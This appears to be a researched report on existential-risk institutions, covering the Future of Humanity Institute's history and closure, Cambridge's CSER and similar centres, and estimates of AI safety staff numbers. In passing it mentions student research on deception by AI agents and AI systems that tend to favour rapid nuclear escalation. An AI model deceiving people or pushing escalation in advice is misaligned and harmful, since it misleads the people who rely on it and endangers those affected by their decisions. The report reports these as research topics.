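
Private donors gave roughly another £1 million before 2016. Together with the money from Amlin and from Martin's school, this brought the institute's funding for its first decade to about £4.4 million. The 2018 grant was worth three times that total.

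### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and sold very well. Meanwhile, FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

The work on human enhancement wound down at about the same time. According to Sandberg, the subject had come to seem less important than AI and global catastrophes, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. He continued some of it himself, so individual researchers kept much of their freedom. But an enhancement specialist who joined in 2006 would have seen the institute's main interest move to other subjects within about five years.

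Sandberg describes FHI's normal method as looking for a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, drawing other people in and then moving on. This required staff who could change subjects, which helps to explain what the institute looked for in applicants.

The success of *Superintelligence* brought in much more money, with fewer conditions. Researchers could now set up their own teams. One worked on biological risks and another on population ethics, which asks how to value the lives of future people. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up the Governance of AI Program, on the reasoning that even a technical solution to AI safety would leave open how companies and governments would use it. The program became FHI's largest team.

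FHI reached its peak just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. By then, money was no longer the main limit on its hiring, and a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went unspent. Sandberg attributes the unspent money to the faculty, which had too few administrators to process new appointments and then stopped most of FHI's hiring.

### Fifteen years of stated goals

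Sandberg collected the goals that FHI published on its website. The main changes were these:

- 2005: to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".
- 2008: to "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity".
- 2011: to clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future. The page also called FHI the leading centre for such questions.
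- 2016: to "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future", with a focus on work that could make the most difference.
- 2017: to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future".
- 2020: much the same, with the addition that FHI was "unique" and "world-leading".

Over time the emphasis moved from understanding the future to improving it. At a strategy meeting in 2011, staff agreed that FHI was mainly about improving humanity's future, and in 2014 they wondered whether to add "understanding" back in. Sandberg maintains that research was always the means of improving it.

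None of these versions of the mission mentions AI or existential risk, even though the institute went from studying human enhancement to employing dozens of people on AI, biosecurity and related subjects. The goals were broad enough to cover all of this work. An applicant in 2012 would have learned more about the institute's research from the titles of its latest conferences than from its mission. After 2022 the website didn't show recent changes because the staff could no longer update it.

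### How FHI chose people

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and then for willingness to work on subjects that did not yet have a clear method. The closing page of the Future of Humanity Institute lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among its disciplines. Sandberg adds that colleagues valued good ideas, intellectual honesty and an interest in other people's subjects. They cared much less about credentials or conventional academic success and tolerated eccentrics. Researchers did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual journals eased as the institute grew.

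This is how the institute saw itself, but some of the evidence is less flattering. To illustrate how good the administrators were, Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who started as an unpaid intern doing office chores and later took a very badly paid administrative job. The example shows commitment, but it also shows that people with excellent credentials were competing for junior posts, and few people can afford to work for nothing.

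Personal connections probably also mattered, at least at the beginning. Bostrom, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler, who joined the institute in 2011, had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to use technology to extend and improve human life. An equally able stranger would have had less chance of coming to Bostrom's attention. These shared ties don't prove favouritism, though, because very few people outside such circles were thinking about these questions in 2005.

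#### Short contracts

New staff usually got contracts for two or three years. Sandberg explains that Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI could only take a chance on an unusual candidate by offering a short contract. He thinks FHI offered to extend the first contracts of "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

On that estimate, about seven in ten had to find another job within two or three years. Sandberg gives the figure from memory and does not say how many of those people wanted to stay. He believes the arrangement attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. Although he does not discuss it, the arrangement may also have put off people with children, a mortgage or a visa that depended on their job.

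#### Research scholars and doctoral students

FHI easily attracted job applicants, but Sandberg recalls that they often seemed "too focused on narrow topics" and had little interest in connecting their research with anybody else's. So in 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme to develop the kind of researchers it wanted. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn from the senior staff and contribute to their work.

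Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician whom colleagues admired for spotting potential, led the programme. Two scholars worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans on a widely used test of whether AI systems give truthful answers. Another scholar, Fin Moorhouse, assisted the philosopher Toby Ord and studied the governance of space. The programme had recruited for less than three years when the hiring freeze in late 2020 stopped new scholars from joining.

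FHI also began to fund doctoral students in 2018. The scholarships went to students at Oxford whose research was close to the institute's own, in subjects that included law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Undergraduates could attend a summer programme. These schemes widened the range of disciplines, but the doctoral scholarships did little for anyone who could not get into Oxford.

#### Operations staff

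Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to hire curious people for operations as well as research. FHI's most successful operations staff understood what the institute was for and contributed to its discussions and even its papers. But the jobs could be punishing. In a tribute that Sandberg includes, Bostrom says Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He meant this as praise, but a generalist considering a similar job could reasonably take it as a warning.

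#### The dispute over university rules

Sandberg claims Oxford's rules made the staff less diverse. He says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He also says the university would let FHI hire only people with a conventional academic background, by which he means postdocs from elite universities. He thinks this put minorities at a disadvantage and in some cases effectively prevented the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

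The argument is plausible, since a rule that favours elite universities will tend to reproduce any inequalities in them. But Sandberg gives no numbers and describes no individual case, and Oxford has not answered this particular charge. There were exceptions to the rules, such as Drexler, an engineer, and Sandberg, a neuroscientist, who both worked for years in a philosophy faculty. The institute also had some choice over whom it encouraged to apply, and the report does not show how much this contributed to the problem.

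### The freeze and the closure

An FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019 the staff listed things that might destroy their institute. Many of them suggested trouble with the university administration, including a hiring freeze. A freeze began in late 2020. The faculty also stopped FHI from raising money.

It occasionally relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but the damage was severe. Short contracts had once let FHI experiment with whom it hired, but they also meant that it had to keep hiring just to stay the same size. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Sandberg particularly regrets the loss of the junior researchers, whom he describes as promising and diverse.

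Senior staff looked for a solution. They considered moving the institute to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of this happened. According to Ough, this was partly because they did not want to give up their connection with Oxford.

In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release an email he had written in 1996, Bostrom published it himself. In it he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would take the remark. He apologised and called the email "disgusting", but some of his colleagues thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere,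 and he returned to work.

Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford has not publicly explained why it closed the institute. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close it. A LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces the statement that Oxford gave to a philosophy blog. In that statement, the university thanked the researchers for an important contribution and said that others at Oxford would probably continue to work in the field. When Ough asked for more detail, the university replied that it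 regularly considers the best structures for its research.

FHI's staff blamed the closure on bureaucracy. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes their closing notice, which refers to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that the university and the funder had both approved, but that FHI could not spend until an administrator had read and written 308 emails.

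The delays sometimes affected urgent work. Early in the pandemic Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it to the whole world. Kulveit wanted to use some of the money to hire outside software engineers. This and other complications made the grant too difficult for the university to accept, and the expansion never happened.

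That is good evidence that Oxford was slow. There is much less evidence for what the former staff who spoke to Ough believed, that someone there was trying to destroy the institute. By Ough's account, FHI had become bigger than the faculty that housed it, and a small administration might have stopped its hiring simply because it could not cope. Bostrom says Oxford told him something close to this, that it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI.

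The institute had also treated the university badly. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues "did not invest enough in university politics", misjudged how their messages would sound, and failed to reorganise properly as they grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Most of the offences were small. Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, for instance, and Ough writes in the magazine version that FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, leaving the faculty to pay the bill.

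Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom as a thinker but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". The criticism carries some weight because it came from a senior colleague who wanted the institute to succeed and still speaks warmly of it.

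FHI's growth may have contributed to its closure. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had heard that the university disliked how many junior people the Research Scholars Programme and the AI governance team were hiring. If so, the institute's main efforts to bring new people into the field helped to bring about its end. But this is hearsay, and another commenter replied that it was misleading or at best a small part of the story.

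The 1996 email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. It could have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023, when FHI badly needed support within Oxford. Bostrom, who is not a neutral source, says he asked the university whether it had and was told no. Oxford has not contradicted him.

Some people suspected that Oxford's philosophers disliked FHI's ideas or its association with effective altruism. That association became more embarrassing in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement, collapsed in fraud. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. But the Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and employed Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, outlasted FHI. It worked in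 a more conventional academic style. The faculty evidently did not object to the subject as such, since within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI.

The order of events suggests that relations between the institute and its administrators broke down, that both were responsible, and that the email made a rescue harder. Ord told colleagues at a farewell gathering that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

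### Where the people and teams went

The most successful group to leave the institute was its AI governance team, which left Oxford in 2021 and became GovAI, an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Its growth since then is some evidence for his view that the university was holding the team back, although funding for AI governance was also becoming easier to find everywhere.

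Other former staff went in several directions:

- Jan Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.
- Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began AI Impacts, which collects expert opinion on the future of AI.
- Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safer AI.
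- Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm.
- Ord and Moorhouse went to Forethought, where Ough places them in 2025, alongside MacAskill.

Bostrom kept writing but told Ough that he had had his fill of academia.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was "of low quality" and possibly harmful. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. According to Ough, the usual reply from FHI's side is that such work is legitimate but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small group.

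It is hard to judge how different things would have been without FHI. Ough thinks somebody would have started the study of AI governance anyway, but later and with fewer experts to draw on. The careers of former staff do not settle the question either, because Leike and Armstrong might well have worked on AI safety without first working at Oxford, and Ough mostly reports the later jobs of prominent people. He and Sandberg say very little about what happened to the many others who left when their first contract ran out.

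## Case history: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and other university centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is a multi-risk centre, where staff study several catastrophic risks and how they interact. It dates from 2012, seven years after FHI, and still operates. Since 2025 it has also taught a master's degree, a way into the field that FHI never offered.

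Most public information about CSER comes from the centre, the university and their funders, who all have reasons to present it well. The most useful recent outside account is Feder's *Physics Today* article, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), though it relies mainly on interviews with people who run such centres. We therefore know much less about CSER's failures than we know about FHI's from Sandberg's memoir.

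### Three founders, three purposes

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer and donor, and they talked about how little research there was on global catastrophic risk. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he rated an accident involving AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the proposed centre, Price was struck that someone with so much experience in the industry took the danger seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had published a book on catastrophic risks in 2003, and the three founded CSER.

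The founders wanted to base the centre at a university for its reputation as well as its experts. Price admitted that the ideas could sound like science fiction, but argued that it would itself be dangerous if this kept serious researchers away. CSER's *About us* quotes the founders' plan to draw on Cambridge's intellectual resources and on "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence".

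At an anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled three visions among the founders: a centre with strong links to the British government, one that would make the subject more prominent, and one for in-depth academic research (CSER, 2021). CSER has tried to be all three, which helps explain why its staff write papers, advise officials and produce teaching material for the public.

CSER was slow to start. Its first postdocs did not arrive until September 2015, almost three years after the centre was announced, whereas FHI had a donor's money when it opened. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, with securing the money and recruiting the team.

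Tallinn thought the field was short of money, talented researchers and a good reputation in 2011. The shortages made one another worse, because academics hesitate to stake their careers on a subject their colleagues may not respect. Lalitha Sundaram, one of the earliest postdocs, was a synthetic biologist in a Cambridge laboratory when she first heard the term "existential risk" at a series of lunchtime discussions. In her first week at CSER, the press ran a piece about supermen saving the world and a list of the top ten risks. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as hype, or as a vanity project for Rees. By 2021 she thought the field had become much more serious. She said this at an internal celebration, but her early doubts are believable because they do not flatter the centre.

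### What the staff work on

*About us* lists four research areas: biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Nuclear war is not among them, but Amadae, the current director, specialises in it and helped write an open-access textbook on nuclear weapons. Its absence from the list need not deter someone who wants to work on nuclear risk.

Much of CSER's work is practical. One researcher developed a bond index to help big investors monitor where their money goes and avoid, for example, fossil fuels or AI. Others have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae told Feder that in these exercises it was surprisingly easy to persuade the leaders to buy more types of weapons. The centre also produced 24 academic publications in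 2022, on subjects including catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.

A staff list that CSER published between 2023 and 2025 includes 18 full-time staff, 10 of them in research posts. It also includes 29 former staff, 20 of whom were still research affiliates, which suggests that many researchers keep a connection with CSER after their contracts end.

### Who pays

CSER has relied on a series of grants. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records an award of $1,606,435 for three years from December 2019. The grant paid for forecasting, policy proposals and contacts with the people who might use them. The foundation accepted the argument that global risks should be studied together because they will not arise in isolation.

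Few institutional funders think in that way. According to *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work*, a talk with a written discussion, funders of large academic grants often prefer particular risks to existential risk in general, and donors commonly support only some of CSER's work. In 2016, for example, CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies only AI, with £10 million over ten years. That grant was worth much more per year than the Templeton award for all global risks together.

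The Future of Life Institute also gave Cambridge $1 million, which allowed CSER to offer its next director a full five-year post. CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Few posts in the field are funded for five years, and an academic with a secure job elsewhere would be unlikely to leave it for a much shorter one.

### The change of director

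Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes have both been CSER's executive director. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took up the five-year post of director in July 2023. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

Amadae joined as Director in March 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, published in May 2026, calls her the "new Director" but says she joined "last year", which is consistent with that date.

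Connelly therefore stayed for at most 20 months. Five years of money can make a post attractive, but it cannot keep anyone in it.

### The master's degree

In October 2025 the first students began CSER's MPhil (a master's degree) in Global Risk and Resilience. About 30 students came from 14 countries, and they had studied subjects that included mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026. Feder reports that they were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work, and that some were interested in staying for a doctorate.

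This picture of where they went is rough, because Feder wrote within weeks of the graduation and gives no numbers for each destination. A graduate who goes into finance may never work on catastrophic risk again. But CSER did not design the course only for future researchers. Its *About the Mphil* also mentions training "well-informed partners" in policy and industry, so a civil servant who understands the subject would count as a success.

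The course takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time. Students take two core modules, on the fundamentals and the frontiers of the subject, and at least four electives, which change each year with staff interests. A shorter module covers methods for thinking about possible futures. The University of Cambridge lists at least 56 hours of classes and ten hours of individual supervision. Students spend most of their time reading and writing on their own.

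Nearly all of the mark comes from written work. A dissertation of up to 12,000 words counts for half, two essays of up to 5,000 words for 20% each, and a shorter essay on futures methods for 5%. The last 5% is for presenting the dissertation research to other students. The course suits someone who needs to write well about uncertain evidence, but anyone who wants to learn to run experiments on AI models would be better off elsewhere.

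#### Getting in

The University of Cambridge gave the official entry standard for 2025 as a good upper second-class degree (the second-highest grade in Britain) in any subject. But CSER's *Application Guide* for the same year asked applicants to confirm that they had or expected a first-class degree, and that their latest degree included something directly related to global risk. Those who could not, including applicants with only an upper second, had about 200 words to explain why they were still suitable.

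For the course starting in October 2027, the University of Cambridge asks for two references, a CV, a transcript, a statement of interest of about 600 words, a research proposal of up to 500 words and two writing samples. The samples should ideally be about global risk, but the selectors accept any subject, which helps people who are changing fields. Each sample must be between 1,500 and 3,000 words, down from 2,500 to 5,000 in the 2025 guide. Referees may be academic or professional, and the proposal does not commit applicants to a topic.

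Cost is another obstacle. Fellowships in this field pay their participants, but master's students have to cover their fees and living costs in Cambridge unless they win a scholarship. Overseas students also pay higher fees than British ones. Applicants who need funding for the 2027 course must apply by 8 December 2026, or by 14 October if they are Americans seeking a Gates Cambridge scholarship. The general deadline is also 8 December, whereas applicants who could pay for themselves had until 30 April for 2025 entry.

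### The doctorate

CSER will admit its first PhD students in October 2027. Its staff could already supervise doctoral students through other departments, but those students had to satisfy a department whose main interest was something else. Under the new scheme, students will agree a topic directly with CSER, and the choice will depend on which supervisors are available.

The degree takes three to four years full-time, or up to seven part-time, and ends with a thesis of no more than 80,000 words. Students start on probation. Towards the end of the first year they submit a plan and 10,000 words of written work, and two assessors question them on it, according to the University of Cambridge.

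Admission will be harder than for the master's degree. The University of Cambridge normally expects a distinction from applicants taking one of its taught MPhils. Those with a lower-level master's degree, or only a first-class undergraduate degree, need exceptional relevant experience. The university describes its future graduates as "uniquely qualified in the sector", but it is too early to know whether employers will agree. A philosophy department might hesitate to appoint someone with a doctorate in global risk, for instance, while a think tank might prefer that degree to a doctorate in philosophy.

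### Other university centres

Feder counts only "a handful" of centres that work on several existential risks. The table lists CSER, FHI and four other centres that people in the field often mention together with CSER. Two of the six did not specialise in catastrophic risk. The Leverhulme centre covers AI in general, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute studied how to do the most good.

| Centre | Main subject | Ways in for students | Status in December 2026 |
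|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, Cambridge | Several catastrophic risks | Master's degree; PhD from 2027 | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Ethics, governance and social effects of AI | Two master's degrees; PhD | Open |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | Several catastrophic risks | Undergraduate course; summer fellowship; research during the year | Open |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Several catastrophic risks | Symposium with a poster session | Open |
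| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | How to do the most good | Summer fellowship; predoctoral programme in economics | Closed July 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Humanity's long-term future | Research Scholars Programme; doctoral scholarships | Closed April 2024 |

The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, at the University of Chicago a few years after CSER opened. It focuses on people at an earlier stage than CSER's students. Undergraduates can take a class called "Are we doomed?", and more than 100 students from around the world have taken part in its ten-week summer research fellowship since 2022. Their topics have included the climate after a nuclear war, tracking pandemics through wastewater, and deception by AI agents. Students at the university have also started an AI safety group, which offers another fellowship. Holz wants to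 create a new academic discipline and hopes to offer a degree eventually. XLab and CSER share a donor, the Future of Life Institute.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative seems to work more as a meeting place than as an employer. The programme for its 2026 symposium lists 16 speakers on AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. More than half came from outside Stanford, including people from RAND, SecureBio and the University of California, Berkeley. A student could meet a future employer there even if the initiative had no jobs to offer.

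The Leverhulme centre has gone furthest into teaching. The University of Cambridge lists three degrees at the centre: a full-time MPhil in the ethics of AI, a part-time master's for working professionals, and a PhD in AI and society. These cover fairness, privacy and employment as well as more extreme dangers. The PhD is open to lawyers, sociologists and psychologists as well as people with technical backgrounds. Many of the centre's students would probably not describe themselves as working on existential risk.

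The Global Priorities Institute was the most conventionally academic of the group. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, whose work on definitions appears earlier. The economist Eva Vivalt succeeded Greaves while on leave from the University of Toronto, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The institute's philosophers, economists and psychologists published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and in some papers they argued against the case for spending heavily on existential risk. Its predoctoral programme was a good route into economics. The institute's *History of GPI* lists 12 places that its alumni went on to, including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

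GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. *History of GPI* gives no reason. The institute may have run out of money, Oxford may have decided to close it, or its staff may have chosen to stop. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its operating costs, on top of earlier support.

### Should one centre study several risks?

Supporters of multi-risk research have two main arguments. One, which Bostrom and Cirkovic made in 2008, is that different disasters can do similar harm. Amadae points out that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all leave people short of food. Suppose the three are independent and each has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. A volcano specialist deciding whether to recommend investing in emergency food would count only the 1%. Someone who considers all three would see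 a chance of nearly 3% that the food will be needed, and might recommend an investment that none of the specialists would. This reasoning supports projects such as Luby's methane reactor.

The other argument is that risks combine. Holz told Feder that when people worry about AI, it is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear weapons, infrastructure or disinformation. Amadae gives the example of a leader who has about 15 minutes to respond to a nuclear warning and turns to an AI system for advice, although some such systems tend to favour rapid escalation. An AI researcher may not know how little time the leader has, and a nuclear strategist may not know how the system behaves, so they need to talk to each other or to somebody who understands both subjects.

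Thinking about combinations can also change the research question. At CSER's anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that researchers should ask how climate change makes the world less safe, for example by leaving countries more vulnerable to other shocks, rather than "how could climate change kill everyone". A researcher who asks only the narrower question might decide that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction and stop there, even though it could matter a great deal without ever killing everyone directly.

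One argument for specialising is that there is so much to know. CSER's researchers once doubted that they could add much on climate change, where they were "a small fish in a very large pond". They became more confident after colleagues did detailed work on responsible investment and fossil fuel production, and studied how climate change contributes to existential risk. Two of those three successes were fairly specialised, though they came from researchers at a multi-risk centre.

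Estimates of the total risk also depend on good specialist knowledge. Rees worries that one person in a laboratory could create a dangerous pathogen. In 2021 Sundaram, who had worked as a synthetic biologist, thought it very unlikely that a single bioterrorist could yet kill large numbers of people, but that this might change over the next 10 to 20 years. The anniversary panel also noted that the largest biological weapons programmes had belonged to governments. Five years of progress in AI and biology may have weakened Sundaram's conclusion, but judging whether it has requires a biologist. A multi-risk centre without one could easily put too much weight on lone attackers and too little on states.

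Specialising also has career advantages. Most academic departments appoint people in a recognised discipline, and many funders prefer work on a particular risk, so a generalist researcher may have fewer jobs and grants to apply for. Holz says his students find it unsatisfying to be told to choose a single threat. Their dissatisfaction is a good reason to offer them a broad course, but it does not show that broad research produces better results.

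The argument for studying risks together is probably strongest for work on surviving disasters, since a food reserve is useful whatever caused the shortage. It is weaker for prevention, since a treaty that limits warheads does nothing about volcanoes. Even in prevention, somebody has to watch for side effects and for dangerous combinations such as AI and nuclear command. A few generalists who work closely with many specialists may be the best arrangement, and it is roughly what the field has. But neither Amadae nor Holz compares what mixed teams and specialist teams have achieved, so the choice still rests on reasoning and examples.

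### How a centre survives in a university

CSER had influential supporters at Cambridge from the beginning. Rees was a former Master of Trinity College and president of the Royal Society, Price held a senior chair in philosophy, and the economist Partha Dasgupta later chaired the management committee. Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen at FHI how neglecting university politics could harm a centre, so he had good reason to run CSER differently. This may well have helped, though outsiders cannot know how often CSER needed protection.

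CSER also has a more suitable home than FHI had. It belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023 for interdisciplinary centres. An engineer or a biologist is less likely to seem out of place in an institute of this kind. The institute also houses the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The centres share some management, and CSER's co-ordinator was also the institute's deputy manager when the staff list was published.

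Teaching gives the university another reason to keep a centre open. Students pay fees, although the centre may not receive all of them, and a university cannot easily close a department halfway through a degree. Teaching can also create more secure jobs. The directory page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists an assistant professor in Global Risk and Resilience. Such a post usually offers better prospects than a postdoc that ends with its grant.

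Teaching a master's degree takes a lot of staff time. Thirty students need about 300 hours of individual supervision a year and can submit more than 700,000 words for marking. CSER's staff were already worried in 2021 about how to divide their time between academic work and advising governments. A researcher who joined mainly to influence policy may not welcome a large teaching load. Teaching also does not explain how CSER survived its first 13 years, because it had no degree of its own until 2025.

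Six centres are too few to show which of these things matters most. The two that closed were both in Oxford's philosophy faculty, both took a great deal of money from Open Philanthropy, and neither ran its own degree. Any or none of these may have made them vulnerable. The Global Priorities Institute suggests that conventional academic success is not enough, since it closed only 15 months after FHI. FHI lasted 19 years, five more than CSER has so far.

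The Leverhulme centre may soon provide a better test. Its £10 million grant was for ten years from 2016, so the money should be running out about now. Meanwhile, the centre has built up three degrees. If it can keep its researchers without another grant of that size, Holz will have a stronger argument for starting a degree at Chicago.

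## Headcounts: how many people work in the field, and on which risks

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on existential risk. Several researchers have counted those who work on AI risk, usually by listing organisations and estimating how many staff each one has. For biosecurity, nuclear risk and multi-risk research, the best available sources are budgets and the staff lists of individual organisations.

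### The 2025 count of AI safety staff

Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, published the most detailed count in September 2025. He estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among part-timers.

He found organisations by searching the web, partly with one of Google's AI research tools, and then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and recent publications, making what he called "an intuitive guess". Where only some of an organisation's staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the proportion. One version of his tables lists 620 technical and 489 non-technical staff at active organisations, and another lists 604 technical and 500 non-technical.

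McAleese names the three largest technical areas as a miscellaneous group, the safety of language models, and interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model). The staff totals from his table give a slightly different order, with about 200 people in the miscellaneous group, about 120 in interpretability and about 80 in language-model safety. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, have 100 people at three employers: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

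Some well-known specialities are tiny. AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered, has 11 people. Agent foundations, which MIRI gave up in 2024, has eight, across three groups. The miscellaneous category also includes people who run training programmes and shared offices, so not all of the 600 are researchers.

These were the largest employers in the version with 620 technical staff:

| Employer | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
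|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | – |
| Apart Research | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | – | 40 |
| METR | 31 | – |

The two government bodies at the top account for more than a tenth of the total. The figure for Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research competitions, is doubtful. The table listed the organization a second time, with 10 staff, and McAleese accepted that this was a mistake.

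People who knew the organisations soon corrected other figures. McAleese gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a researcher there said it had about 18 technical staff. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

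Readers also complained that the list had few Chinese groups and missed many academics who do safety research without calling it that. One commenter noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years since his previous count. If he had missed as many people this time, the commenter reasoned, the true technical total would be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or between 900 and 1,200. But McAleese had also changed how he estimated past years, so only part of that revision came from finding people he had overlooked.

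McAleese does not appear to have published an update in 2026. His count is probably now too low even by his own definition, because funding has increased greatly since he made it. Coefficient Giving, for example, plans to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year.

### How fast the field has grown

McAleese's earlier count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers in 2022. The total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, a compound rate of about 40% a year. The number of technical researchers grew by 26% a year and the number of non-technical researchers by 71%.

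The curves McAleese fitted to his 2025 data give much lower growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. This is partly because the curves start in 2010, and growth was slow until about 2020.

The other part arises because McAleese, who had no staff numbers for past years, gave each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since it opened. His data therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety staff from its founding in 2010 onwards. An organisation that grew from five people to 50 would show no growth, and the total rises only when a new organisation opens. This overstates the field's past size and so understates its growth. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI that year. The model gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

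In 2022 he had assumed instead that each group started from zero and grew steadily to its current size, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year for technical researchers. Neither rate measures how many people organisations hired.

The 40% figure is also imperfect, because the two counts cover different people. Ten of the non-technical organisations in the 2025 table, with 107 staff in total, had opened before 2022 but did not appear by name in the earlier count. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which study the effects of AI on society much more broadly. Excluding all ten would lower growth to about 35% a year. But the 2022 count also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, and the 2025 tables name only a few such people. Leaving those 80 out of the 2022 count would raise growth to about 50%. So 40% is a reasonable rough figure for those three years,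 unlike 21%.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, has made its own estimates. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This supports McAleese's 2022 figure, but the two estimates are only partly independent because Hilton used McAleese's data as one of three inputs.

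The other two inputs were AI Watch, a database of people and organisations, and an estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science. The three gave average figures of 196, 267 and 580 for technical staff, with the highest coming from the method that covered universities most thoroughly. Hilton combined them using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to an unusually high number than an ordinary average does, and got roughly 310. The same method gave just over 100 for governance and strategy.

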